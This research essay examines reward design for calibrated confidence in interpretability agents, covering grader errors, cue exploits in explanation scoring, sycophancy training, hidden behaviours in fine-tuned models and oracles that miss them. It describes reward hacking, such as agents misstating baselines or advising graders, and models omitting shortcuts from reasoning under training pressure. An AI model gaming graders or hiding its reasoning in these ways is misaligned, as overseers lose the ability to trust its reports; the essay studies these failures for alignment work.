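All these rewards depend on a grader, and a grader's mistakes distort the agent's confidence much as wrong labels on planted targets do. The difference is that a grader may err more often on false claims than on true ones, or the reverse. Let $a$ be the probability that the grader marks a false claim right, and $b$ (no longer the base rate) the probability that it marks a true claim wrong. A claim with probability $p$ of being true then has probability

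$$\tilde p = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

of earning a mark of "right". A proper scoring rule therefore teaches the agent to state $\tilde p$. With $p = 0.6$, $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, the best report is 0.48 + 0.04 = 0.52.

If the error rates are the same for every claim, this does limited harm. Here $\tilde p = 0.1 + 0.7p$, so the agent's confidence ranges from 10% for a claim that is certainly false to 80% for one that is certainly true. The claims stay in the same order, and a researcher who knows the rates can recover the true probability, (0.52 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.6.

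Grader error rates that depend on a claim's wording are more dangerous. Suppose the grader accepts half of all false claims when they are written in fluent technical language. A claim with a 60% chance of being true then passes with probability 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68, and the RLCR reward for stating the probability of passing as confidence rises from 0.27 to 0.46. The agent learns to write in this style and state higher confidence, although the evidence has not changed. If the same grader judged its calibration, the agent would look perfectly calibrated. Only a sample of claims with more reliable labels would show the problem.

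A rule can also pass some tests of explanations without using the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined the data researchers use to score explanations of features. In one common test, called *fuzzing*, a language model reads an explanation and a short text with some words marked, and decides whether the marked words fit the explanation. Half of the score comes from texts in which the feature is active (positives) and half from texts in which it is not (negatives).

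Neuronpedia, a public website of model features and explanations, stores many fuzzing runs. In positives, its software marks only tokens where the feature reaches at least 30% of its peak. In negatives, it marks tokens at random positions, and the number it marks is the average number of tokens per positive where the feature is active, however weakly. On GPT-2 small, negatives therefore have 3.6 marks on average and positives have 1.9, so a rule that only counts marks can help tell them apart.

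| Test | What the rule uses | Rule | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, 500 GPT-2 features | Number of marks, given the number in negatives | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, 500 other GPT-2 features | Number of marks alone | 0.902 | 0.844 |
| Fuzzing, 27 runs on Gemma | Number of marks, given the number in negatives | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Simulation, 400 GPT-2 XL neurons | Order of the texts in the file | 0.227 | 0.160 |

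The fuzzing scores are balanced accuracies, so guessing scores 0.5. In *simulation*, a model reads the explanation and predicts the activation at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. OpenAI's simulation files list the texts with the highest activations first, so a rule that uses only the order of the texts scores higher than GPT-4 using the explanation.

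Chen found that a high score on these tests is weak evidence for an explanation, because a rule with no access to the explanation can score higher. The language models do not appear to rely on the cues. Neither of the two scorers Chen checked followed the number of marks, and removing the cues left one scorer's results about the same. Chen also found no evidence that published rankings of features are wrong.

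Chen trained a small scorer on Neuronpedia's stored texts without any explanations, and it reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with explanations. A grader trained on such data could learn to ignore the explanation. Every explanation of a feature would then earn about the same reward, so an agent trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO would learn almost nothing about explaining, and its stated confidence would settle at the grader's usual pass rate. An agent could also use its explanation to advise the grader, for example to answer yes when few words are marked.

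Before using a score as a reward, researchers should compare it with the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation, and with the score for a shuffled explanation, meaning one written for a different feature. On texts cut at random places, one commercial model's simulation score was 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so a reward based on that score does depend on what the agent writes.

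### Rewards for agreement

A grader may also favour explanations that match what it already believes. Human auditors often start with a suspicion, and a language model grader may remember a published circuit. An agent trained on their verdicts could learn to confirm the grader's expectations and to sound confident when doing so.

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested an extreme version on general-knowledge questions. Qwen3-8B received +1 for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, with up to 0.5 more for language that sounded certain. After 750 training steps, its calibration error on 1,000 multiple-choice questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model and 0.099 for a copy fine-tuned on correct answers.

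Despite the paper's title, these differences are well within what chance could produce ($p = 0.38$ and $p = 0.41$). The training may have been too weak, since the original model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. Sahoo also measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer options, not from what the model wrote. A reward for sounding certain would act most directly on the wording, so the experiment doesn't show how such training affects the confidence a model expresses in writing.

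### When a reward reaches the reasoning

So far, an auditor may be able to detect gaming by reading the agent's reasoning. For example, the agent might call an explanation a guess in its reasoning and then report it with 90% confidence. This check works only if training has not taught the agent to leave out such remarks.

Google analysed an existing small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts on a model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026; highlighted by Cheng, 2026, in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Over the run, words related to reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a high reward) became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that indicate such shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

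If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those features, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, while the ones the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run where the reward was computed without the reasoning, mentions stayed about constant, which suggests that training pressure on the reasoning caused the omissions. Developers can apply such pressure by accident. Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in around 8% of episodes, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

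The analogy with confidence reports is close when a reward penalises an admission whether or not it is true. If a grader marks down reports that mention failed experiments, the agent can score higher by leaving them out. Abstain-R1 similarly penalises declining an answerable question, so on those questions admitting ignorance scores lower than a wrong guess.

A proper scoring rule penalises both unwarranted confidence and unwarranted doubt, so an agent that hides its doubts loses reward. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* distinguishes rewards that are "in conflict" with readable reasoning from those that are "orthogonal" or "aligned". For example, a length penalty that forces a model to use ambiguous abbreviations is in conflict. By the same logic, a scoring rule on stated confidence should be aligned with honest reporting, provided that the grader's marks are accurate.

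The conflict returns when the grader is unreliable. Suppose admitting an ambiguous patching result makes the grader check a claim more carefully, so that it accepts only 10% of false claims instead of 50%. For the claim with a 60% chance of being true, the admission cuts the average reward from 0.46 to 0.27, so the agent earns more by not mentioning the result. The grader might need to see the experiments to judge the claim, but it doesn't need to see the agent's private reasoning. Google's comparison run suggests that a model's reasoning stays more candid when it isn't used to compute the reward. An auditor could then check the reported confidence against that reasoning.

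## Reporting support claim by claim

With an accurate grader, a proper scoring rule can train an agent to state how probable each claim is, but not to report what that probability is based on. An agent that recalls a published circuit can be well calibrated even if its own experiments added no evidence, so a reader can't tell from its confidence alone what the investigation found.

### Probability, support and kind of evidence

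For each claim, a report could give three separate things:

- the probability that the claim is true
- how far the experiments moved that probability
- what kind of evidence the experiments produced, such as an observation or the result of an intervention

The table applies this to the attention head in GPT-2 small that helps finish sentences about Mary and John. The numbers are invented. Support is the likelihood ratio $L$, which is how many times more probable the agent's results are if the claim is true than if it is false. It equals the claim's odds after the experiments divided by its odds before them, where a probability $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$.

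| Claim | Before | After | Support $L$ | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head copies a name forward | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | None from this run |
| Removing the head makes the right name less probable | 0.50 | 0.90 | 9 | Intervention |
| The head reads mainly from the person who is not acting | 0.60 | 0.95 | 13 | Observation |
| The head carries no information about which name it is | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.08 | Observation |

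The first two claims have the same confidence but very different support, and this affects what a reader can learn from them. Suppose an auditor has read the published paper and already gives a claim 90%. If the agent's 90% comes from remembering the same paper, the auditor should stay at 90%. If the agent started at 50% and its experiments moved it to 90%, the auditor can multiply odds of 9 by a likelihood ratio of 9. The new odds are 81, or about 98.8%. (This assumes that the agent's experiments don't share the paper's mistakes.)

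Scoring rules don't reflect this difference because they depend only on the stated confidence and on whether the claim is true. Under RLCR, both agents receive an average reward of 0.9², or 0.81. If the reward also includes a penalty for each experiment, the agent that recalls the circuit scores higher. Its calibration may then fail on a model that nobody has studied, because it has nothing to recall.

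### Scoring what the experiments add

The reward below is a construction to show what paying for support would involve, not a method taken from a published training experiment. Let $q_0$ be the probability that a separate run gives the claim when it receives the same question but cannot run experiments. The agent runs its experiments, states a confidence of $q$, and earns

$$G = \begin{cases} \ln\dfrac{q}{q_0} & \text{if the claim is true,} \\[2ex] \ln\dfrac{1-q}{1-q_0} & \text{if it is false.} \end{cases}$$

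This is the earlier reward for beating a base rate, with $q_0$ replacing the base rate. An agent that moves from 0.5 to 0.9 earns 0.59 if the claim is true and loses 1.61 if it is false. If such claims are true 90% of the time, it earns 0.37 on average. An agent that starts at 0.9 and stays there earns 0 whether or not the claim is true.

The reward is still proper. If the true probability given the results is $p$, an honest agent averages

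$$p\ln\frac{p}{q_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q_0},$$

which is zero when $p = q_0$ and positive otherwise.

The agent must not set $q_0$ itself. If it starts at 0.5, reaches 0.9, and reports that it started at 0.01, its average reward rises from 0.37 to 3.82 even though its experiments are the same. Similarly, if the model being trained is used for the separate run, it could learn to state bad probabilities whenever it has no tools. Using a frozen copy for that run avoids this problem.

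The frozen copy also has to be calibrated. Suppose it assigns 95% probability to claims that are true 60% of the time. An agent that runs no experiments and states 60% would get an average reward of 0.56 for correcting the frozen copy's overconfidence. That is more than the agent whose experiments moved its probability from 0.5 to 0.9 would get.

Even with a good $q_0$, this reward produces the same training as the ordinary logarithmic score if all runs on a question assess the same claim. Those runs share the same $q_0$ and the same truth value, so the two rewards differ only by a constant, which disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean reward for that question.

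When the agent chooses its own claims, the reward encourages it to choose ones that its experiments can settle, including ones it can refute. Refuting a claim with a $q_0$ of 0.5 earns up to 0.69, so the agent might fill its report with things the component does not do. Fixing the list of claims in advance would prevent this.

To teach an agent to report how well its evidence supports a claim, researchers would have to train it to report a second number. For each claim, the agent could write one probability that uses its experiments and one that ignores them. Training would use a scoring rule to compare the first with the truth, and would penalize the second by its squared difference from $q_0$. $L$ can be calculated from the two probabilities, and the agent would gain nothing by understating the one that ignores its experiments. Comparing that probability with $q_0$ does not require a planted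 answer, although calibrating the frozen copy does.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure similar to $G$. A judge model answers questions about a text it cannot see, with and without an explanation of the target's activations. The measure is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the judge gives the correct answer in the two cases. $G$ differs in that it measures what the experiments add for the agent rather than what an explanation adds for a judge.

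### Withholding the results

A researcher can check whether an agent's confidence depends on its experiments by removing the tool outputs before the agent writes its report, or by replacing them with outputs from the same experiments on a different component. The table shows the confidence that three imaginary agents would give to the same claim.

| Outputs the agent sees | Recalls the answer | Uses the results | Notices only that experiments ran |
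|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| None | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| From another component | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Removing the outputs identifies the agent that recalls the answer, but it doesn't distinguish the other two agents from each other. Only the swap identifies the third agent, which becomes confident after any experiment, whatever the result.

The two versions measure different things. Lek and colleagues also give their judge an explanation of a closely related text, such as "Bob lent Alice a book" in place of "Alice lent Bob a book". They split the resulting drop into the benefit of the right explanation and the harm of the wrong one. Swapped experiment outputs can likewise lower confidence by pointing to a different answer, so the drop after removing the outputs is the better estimate of support.

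If the agent's notes contain a line such as "the effect was 0.97, so the hypothesis holds", the agent can still see the result after the researcher removes the output. The researcher has to remove the notes too, or have the agent write new ones. Swapped outputs should have the same format as the originals and a plausible size, or the agent may notice the swap.

A case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows why the test is worth running. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. Two methods of reading its internals suggested that it had computed 491 beforehand and relied on that answer instead of the tool's.

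Here the model was right to distrust the tool. Confidence that stays high therefore shows only that the tool's output did not support the claim, not that the claim is false or even that the agent reasoned badly. An honest report would have given the output and explained why the model rejected it.

The size of the drop would make a poor reward, because an agent could maximise it by stating very low confidence whenever outputs are missing, just as it could by setting its own $q_0$. Using the drop to check the support that the agent reports is safer.

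### Observation or intervention

A likelihood ratio doesn't indicate what kind of claim the evidence supports. An agent can be almost certain that a layer's activations predict refusals and still know little about whether the layer causes them. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, separates three levels of evidence and uses refusal as its example.

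| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at a layer predict whether the model refuses | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism |
| For one prompt that got past the model's safeguards, a particular change would have caused a refusal | The change would have worked in this case | The same change works on other prompts |

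The second row applies to most circuit research. Patching can show that a component is sufficient to change an output, but another component might have the same effect. By this standard, the effects of 0.97 and 0.99 that HyVE measured support the claim that the MLP's output controls how the model treats the letter x on the tested inputs. They don't rule out contributions from other components.

Joshi and colleagues then compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. They counted "correlates with" as a claim about observation, "causally affects" as one about intervention, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as claims at the third level. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% were worded above the level of their evidence. Most were one level too high, typically a patching result described as "the circuit". About 12% were two levels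 too high, such as a claim that a model "encodes" something, based on a classifier's accuracy.

The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain it. The rate averaged 64% for papers on finding circuits and 35% for applied work.

These figures measure how claims are worded, not whether the findings are correct. Many researchers use "encodes" informally to mean "can be decoded from", and the coding rules made no allowance for hedges such as "may encode". When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting claims that seemed too strong only because of such conventions, the rate fell to 47.0%. Claude Opus 4.5 made the original annotations, and seven language models that repeated them agreed only moderately on the size of the gaps.

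Interpretability agents have probably learned their wording from papers like these, so they likely have the same habit. Training against it would be fairly easy, because a program can check the log of a run for whether the agent patched or removed anything. If the agent did neither, any claim it labelled "intervention" is wrong, and the program can mark it wrong without a planted answer. An agent could get around this check by running one irrelevant patch, so each label would have to name the experiment it relies on, and a grader would have to check that the experiment bears on the claim.

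### Making a weaker claim

When the evidence is too weak for a claim, the agent can make a less specific claim instead of stating the original with low confidence or dropping it. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* describes a way to do this after a model has written its answer. The method splits the answer into claims, proposes less specific versions of each, and keeps the most specific version whose calibrated confidence is high enough.

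Suppose the agent could say any of the following about an MLP, and the reader wants claims that are at least 75% probable:

| Version | Probability |
|---|---|
| The MLP detects the letter x and nothing else | 0.60 |
| The MLP responds more strongly to x than to other letters | 0.85 |
| The MLP responds to some property of the current token | 0.99 |

The method would report the second version rather than the third because it selects the most specific acceptable claim, whereas an ordinary accuracy or calibration reward would favour the safest one. On LongFact, a set of questions requiring long factual answers, the method raised a score that penalises excessive precision from 0.846 to 0.913 while keeping 93.8% of the original specificity.

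An agent could weaken the causal wording of a claim in the same way, from "computes refusal" to "changes refusal when altered" to "predicts refusal". The method has been evaluated on factual answers, and applying it to interpretability would require calibrated confidence for each version of each claim.

### What a reconstruction reward teaches

Researchers have trained models that explain activations with several rewards, none of which includes stated confidence or support. The best known belongs to the *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, the pair of models from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in which a verbaliser describes an activation $\mathbf{h}$ in words $z$ and a reconstructor rebuilds it from them. The verbaliser's basic reward is

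$$r = -\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}(z) \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{h}}(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. Both models first learn from summaries in which Claude guesses what a model reading a text would be thinking about. After that, training needs no labels.

This is attractive for judging support because a true description should help to rebuild the activation more than a false one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more, on average, than losing a false one. But the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims, and training did not reduce the rate of false claims. For Opus 4.6, a judge model accepted 64% of claims about a text's theme, 28% of those naming a person or other entity, and 24% of those giving a specific detail.

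Lek and colleagues found higher rates in four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, where the text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims. When they trained their own NLAs on three models, contradicted and unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The descriptions also became more useful to the judge that used them to answer questions.

One of their examples suggests how both can happen. The text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description calls him Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong and would mislead a human reader. A reconstructor can still use them, because they correctly indicate that the text is about someone's real name, and two of them resemble the right surname.

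*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) conjectures a more general explanation. The reward favours descriptions that distinguish one activation from another, which is not the same as favouring true descriptions over false ones. Two descriptions of the same activation that differ in a single claim are nearly the same text, so the reconstructor will probably produce nearly the same activation from both.

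The two models could also develop a private code, with wording that carries information the reconstructor can use but a human reader cannot see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction. Dingeto (2026) is more pessimistic in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. Models in those experiments passed reconstruction tests by using private codes or conveying only the gist, and training against the test led to collapse or gaming. The remedy that worked was to train the target model so that its activations contained the relevant information in a readable form, which developers can do but an auditor who receives a finished model cannot.

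Lek and colleagues identify another weakness and partly repair it. The best possible reconstruction depends only on the average of all the activations that fit a description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, as all four directions do, so it scores no higher than an empty description.

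Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds noise to the activation and rewards descriptions that help a model remove it. In the same example, the reward for "horizontal" is about ln 2, or 0.69, because the word halves the possibilities. With this reward, most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, but the share was 72% instead of 84% on Qwen2.5-7B, 61% instead of 78% on Gemma-3-12B, and 73% instead of 81% on Apertus-v1.5-8B.

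All these checks again compare claims with the text the target was reading, not with what it computed. A claim can fail them and still describe the target correctly, because the target may have inferred something that isn't in the text.

### Rewarding true or recoverable content

Another approach is to reward true claims directly. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) added such a reward to NLAs already trained for 500 steps. Claude Opus 4.8 read the text and several possible continuations, then scored each description from 1 to 9 for accuracy. These scores accounted for about half of the variation in the reward. After 50 more steps, claims about the text were substantially more accurate. The NLAs became worse at detecting concepts that the researchers had injected into the target's activations, but other results changed little.

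An earlier attempt penalised false claims throughout training and produced vague, hedged descriptions. For an announcement about a university's Korean language programme, the ordinary NLA invented a "Korean language club at Loyola Chicago". The NLA trained with the penalty described an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". This is the clearest evidence so far that a reward can make an interpretability model vaguer, although the reward was for truth, not calibration. In the short version, a judge's vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

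The judge's instructions also exclude statements about the target's inner state, which are the claims that matter most for interpretability. The judge cannot check these statements, so they do not affect the reward. An NLA might still become more careful about them as a side effect of training.

Bazzani and Mossing did test one kind of claim about the target itself, which belongs to the third level of evidence. They gave Qwen3-8B a multiple-choice question with a misleading hint and asked whether the hint had caused its wrong answer. They checked this by rerunning the question without the hint. Neither longer training nor any of their improvements clearly helped a judge tell from the NLA's descriptions whether the hint was the cause. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

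*Activation verbalisation through preference optimisation*, or AVPO, rewards content that a reader can recover. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, train an "inverter" to rebuild the original text from a single activation. A separate model then answers questions using only the rebuilt text. The reward is

$$R = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A .$$

Here $G$ scores an answer about the gist (earlier it stood for the gain from experiments), and $D$ scores an answer about a detail. $A$ measures how well the names and numbers in the rebuilt text match those in the original, with a penalty for both missing and invented ones. The researchers sample eight texts for each activation and use DPO to make high-scoring ones more probable than low-scoring ones.

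The table compares the inverters before and after several rounds of this training. The score is the average for gist and detail, and a text counts as repetitive if at least half of its four-word sequences are repeats.

| Target and inverter | Score | Questions answered | Repetitive texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, same model | 0.458 → 0.608 | 97.1% → 92.9% | 0.6% → 28.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B | 0.389 → 0.624 | 96.5% → 88.9% | 1.5% → 36.6% |
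| Mistral-Small-24B, same model | 0.473 → 0.587 | 97.3% → 92.8% | 0.3% → 55.5% |
| Mistral-Small-24B, Qwen3-4B | 0.411 → 0.638 | 97.1% → 91.3% | 0.5% → 30.3% |

The best competing methods scored 0.492 on Llama and 0.516 on Mistral, so the gains are large. A refusal scores zero for that question, the same as a completely wrong answer, so the lower answer rate is not learned abstention. Badly repetitive texts that leave out the needed fact may explain part of the lower rate.

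Zhao and colleagues also tried the Llama inverter on 250 one-sentence summaries of patients. With AVPO, the system invented a patient name in 10% of cases, compared with 87% to 99% for three methods that answer questions directly from activations. But the rate was only 6% before any preference training, so the reward did not cause the difference. The two-step design is a more likely cause, because the answering model can see that the text contains no name. The training also lowered accuracy on the patient's sex from 96% to 70%, which is what the answering model scored with no text.

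The design helps with reporting support because a reader can check the rebuilt text to see what an answer is based on. However, the reward is the same whether a detail came from the activation or was a correct guess by the inverter.

### A confidence for every sentence

The closest existing rewards to the one needed here come from training on long factual answers. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) train language models to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A fact-checking model with access to evidence gives sentence $i$ a score $f_i$ between 0 and 1. If $c_i$ is the stated confidence, rescaled to the same range, the reward for $n$ sentences is

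$$r = \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 + \frac{f_i\ln c_i + (1-f_i)\ln(1-c_i)}{R_{\max}}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ and $R_{\max}$ set the scale. This is the logarithmic score, averaged over sentences, and the model does best by stating the score it expects from the fact-checker.

On three sets of questions, the trained models were better calibrated than methods that sample many answers, and about 20 times faster. They could also add confidences to a fixed text, one sentence at a time. An interpretability agent could annotate a finished report this way, and researchers could compare several agents on the same claims.

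The reward does not penalise a false sentence with low confidence, so on its own it would allow deliberate errors. Zhang and colleagues add smaller rewards for informative answers and correct formatting, which should limit this. Averaging over sentences also favours truisms, as RLCR does when an agent chooses its own claims.

One could remove much of this advantage by subtracting the score that a separate run without experiments would get on each sentence. Combined with a fixed list of claims, this would bring LoVeC close to rewarding support, but nobody appears to have tried it.

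Researchers also disagree about whether to use one reward or two when an answer contains many confidences. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model should learn its sentences and their confidences together. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, found that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward led the model to report high confidence in everything. GRPO scores whole answers, and two answers to the same question usually make different claims. The difference in their rewards therefore depends mostly on their claims and only slightly on how well calibrated their confidences are.

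Their method, CURE, trains confidence and claims separately. It first takes an answer split into claims, has another model correct the confidence given for each, and uses DPO to train the model to prefer the corrected version. Both versions make the same claims, so they differ only in confidence. A later stage rewards the claims without training the confidence tokens. Each true claim adds 0.4 and each false one subtracts 0.6, so making a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being true.

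On FactBench, a set of varied factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.541 for the original model to 0.667. On biographies it was 0.676, slightly below the original model's 0.691, although the share of correct claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%.

CURE's corrections also show how easily probability and support get mixed up. The correcting model assigns a confidence above 0.8 to claims that the retrieved evidence supports, near 0 to unsupported ones, and about 0.5 to those where the evidence is inconclusive. A well-known fact would get the same 0.5 as a coin toss if the search found nothing useful. An interpretability agent trained this way might state 50% for a circuit that it remembers correctly but failed to test. If it reported probability and support separately, it could state a probability of 90% and a likelihood ratio of 1.

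## Where no planted answer exists

Auditors want to use interpretability agents on ordinary models, where nobody has planted an answer. Calibration can weaken even between similar tasks, as it did for models trained with RLCR. An interpretability agent moving to ordinary models would face a bigger change, because hidden behaviours are probably rarer there than in the models it trained on and may leave different traces.

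### Rarer behaviours

Suppose an agent finds evidence that is six times more probable if the target has a hidden behaviour than if it has none. If 80% of the training targets have one, the odds start at 4 to 1 and the evidence raises them to 24 to 1, so training teaches the agent to state 96%. If only 5% of real targets have one, the odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to 6 to 19, and the correct confidence is 24%. (AuditBench is more extreme, since every target there has a planted behaviour.)

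Out of 1,000 real targets, 50 would then have a hidden behaviour. If the evidence turns up in 60% of those and in 10% of the other 950, the agent finds it in 30 models with a hidden behaviour and 95 without. It reports a hidden behaviour in all 125 with 96% confidence, but 95 of the reports are false alarms. Under an abstention reward with a threshold of 75%, the agent's learned confidence implies an average gain of 0.84 points per report, but the actual result would be an average loss of 2.04.

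The ranking survives better than the numbers. If the evidence is as strong as it was in training, the shift multiplies the odds of every such claim by the same factor, so the AUROC stays the same and an auditor can still use the confidences to decide which models to examine first. An auditor who knows the real share can also correct them. If $\pi$ is the share of training targets with a hidden behaviour and $\pi'$ is the real share, a stated confidence of $q$ becomes $q'$, where

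$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)} .$$

Nobody knows how common hidden behaviours really are. If the share were 1%, the 96% would fall to 6%, and if it were 20%, it would fall to 60%. The likelihood ratio of 6 doesn't depend on the share, so two readers who disagree about the share can both use the ratio. This is another reason for agents to report support separately from probability.

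Researchers could also vary the share during training and state it in the prompt. This might not work well, because models trained with a penalty stated in the prompt responded only weakly to it.

### Why planted behaviours may be easy to read

The correction assumes that evidence from planted and ordinary models is equally strong. But most planted models are made by *narrow fine-tuning*, in which nearly every training example concerns the same topic or habit, and this may leave unusually clear traces.

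Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 planted models with the models they came from. They ran each pair on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. These differences often revealed the planted topics, even though the texts were unrelated to them. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference translated into words such as "culinary". When the researchers added this difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista, the model wrote about a cake-baking method.

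They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what each model had been fine-tuned to do. A grader scored its answers from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Broadly right (2 or more) | Detailed (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its training error by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along the difference between the two models and replaced it with the original model's value. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. The third, Gemma 3 1B, was sensitive to replacements in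 general. The broad fine-tuning that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. When half the data was unrelated text, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found this remedy less reliable. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

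Their study also controls for how often a model shows its behaviour, which might have made some models easier to interpret than others in earlier comparisons. They trained 61 small models to believe false facts about cakes, prefer Italian food, or bring up submarines when discussing the military. Within each group, they adjusted the training until the models showed the behaviour at similar rates.

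The behaviour was still much harder to identify in some models than in others. The hardest usually included models that acquired it during a rerun of the original model's preference training, which is closer to how a behaviour might arise by accident. It was also hard to identify in models that learned it from the answers of another model with the planted behaviour. With activation oracles, an investigator identified it in these models 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% in models trained on it directly. An agent that had learned to state 41% confidence on the directly trained models would be badly overconfident on the models that learned from another's answers, even though both kinds behave alike. The models tested have only about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, so the gap may differ in larger models.

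Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) defend tests with known answers despite such gaps in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. Auditors need interpretability tools most where nothing else can check the result, so any test with known answers will differ from real use. But if a tool fails on a question it should find easy, there is little reason to trust it on harder ones. By the same reasoning, tests on planted targets can rule out a badly calibrated agent. Passing is weaker evidence, though it would be stronger if the agent stayed calibrated on targets planted by methods not used in its training.

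### Oracles that miss what a model hides

When traces are fainter, a search that finds nothing is also weaker evidence that nothing is there. Suppose half of all targets have a hidden behaviour, and the agent's tools detect 90% of them with no false alarms. If the agent finds nothing, there is a 91% chance that nothing is there. If the tools detect only 20% of natural behaviours, the chance falls to 56%, but an agent trained on the easier targets would still report 91%.

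Detection can be especially poor when an oracle learns from the very model it has to audit. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained oracles on the activations of each version. One might expect an oracle trained on the "leaf" model to become a specialist in reading it, but the opposite happened. On models that had trained only on the word game and still gave hints, the results were:

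| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the hidden word |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

The gap was smaller for models trained to refuse all requests for the word, which every oracle found hard to read.

The blind spot is in the oracle, not the target. On a target that hid both "leaf" and "moon", the original oracle gave "moon" an average probability of 0.32 when the target was giving hints. The oracle trained on the "moon" model gave "moon" only 0.14, but was slightly better than the original at reading "leaf".

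The oracle still extracts the hidden word but doesn't turn it into an answer. A simple classifier could tell from the "leaf" oracle's late-layer activations which of the five words the target was hiding, with 93% accuracy on hints. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's fine-tuning from a group of middle layers, the probability of the hidden word rose by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

The oracle also does not reliably become less certain. When reading hints from the "leaf" model, the "leaf" oracle gave its top word an average probability of 0.86 but gave "leaf" only 0.28. The original oracle gave its top word 0.80 and "leaf" 0.63. Sampling the oracle's answer many times could therefore produce strong agreement on a wrong word.

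Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues tested a harder and more realistic case, in which the oracle starts as a copy of a model with the quirk. An auditor would face this if a behaviour emerged during a model's original training, since there might be no earlier version without it. The researchers built one oracle from a model that prefers Italian food and another from a model fixated on submarines. Each oracle rarely identified its own quirk in other models, regardless of how those models had acquired it, but detected the other quirk about as well as an oracle built from a neutral model. Oracles built from secret-word models showed the same weakness.

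Their explanation is that an oracle learns to ignore whatever is always present. They split an activation into two parts,

$$\mathbf{h}(x) = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{d}(x),$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average activation of the model that supplies the training data and $\mathbf{d}(x)$ depends on the text $x$. The training questions are about the text, so the oracle gains nothing by describing $\boldsymbol{\mu}$. If the model carries a trace of Italian food everywhere, the trace becomes part of what the oracle learns to leave out. They offer this as an intuition rather than a proof, but it also fits Bersia and Gaintseva's results, where the oracles started from an ordinary model and only the training activations came from the model hiding a word.

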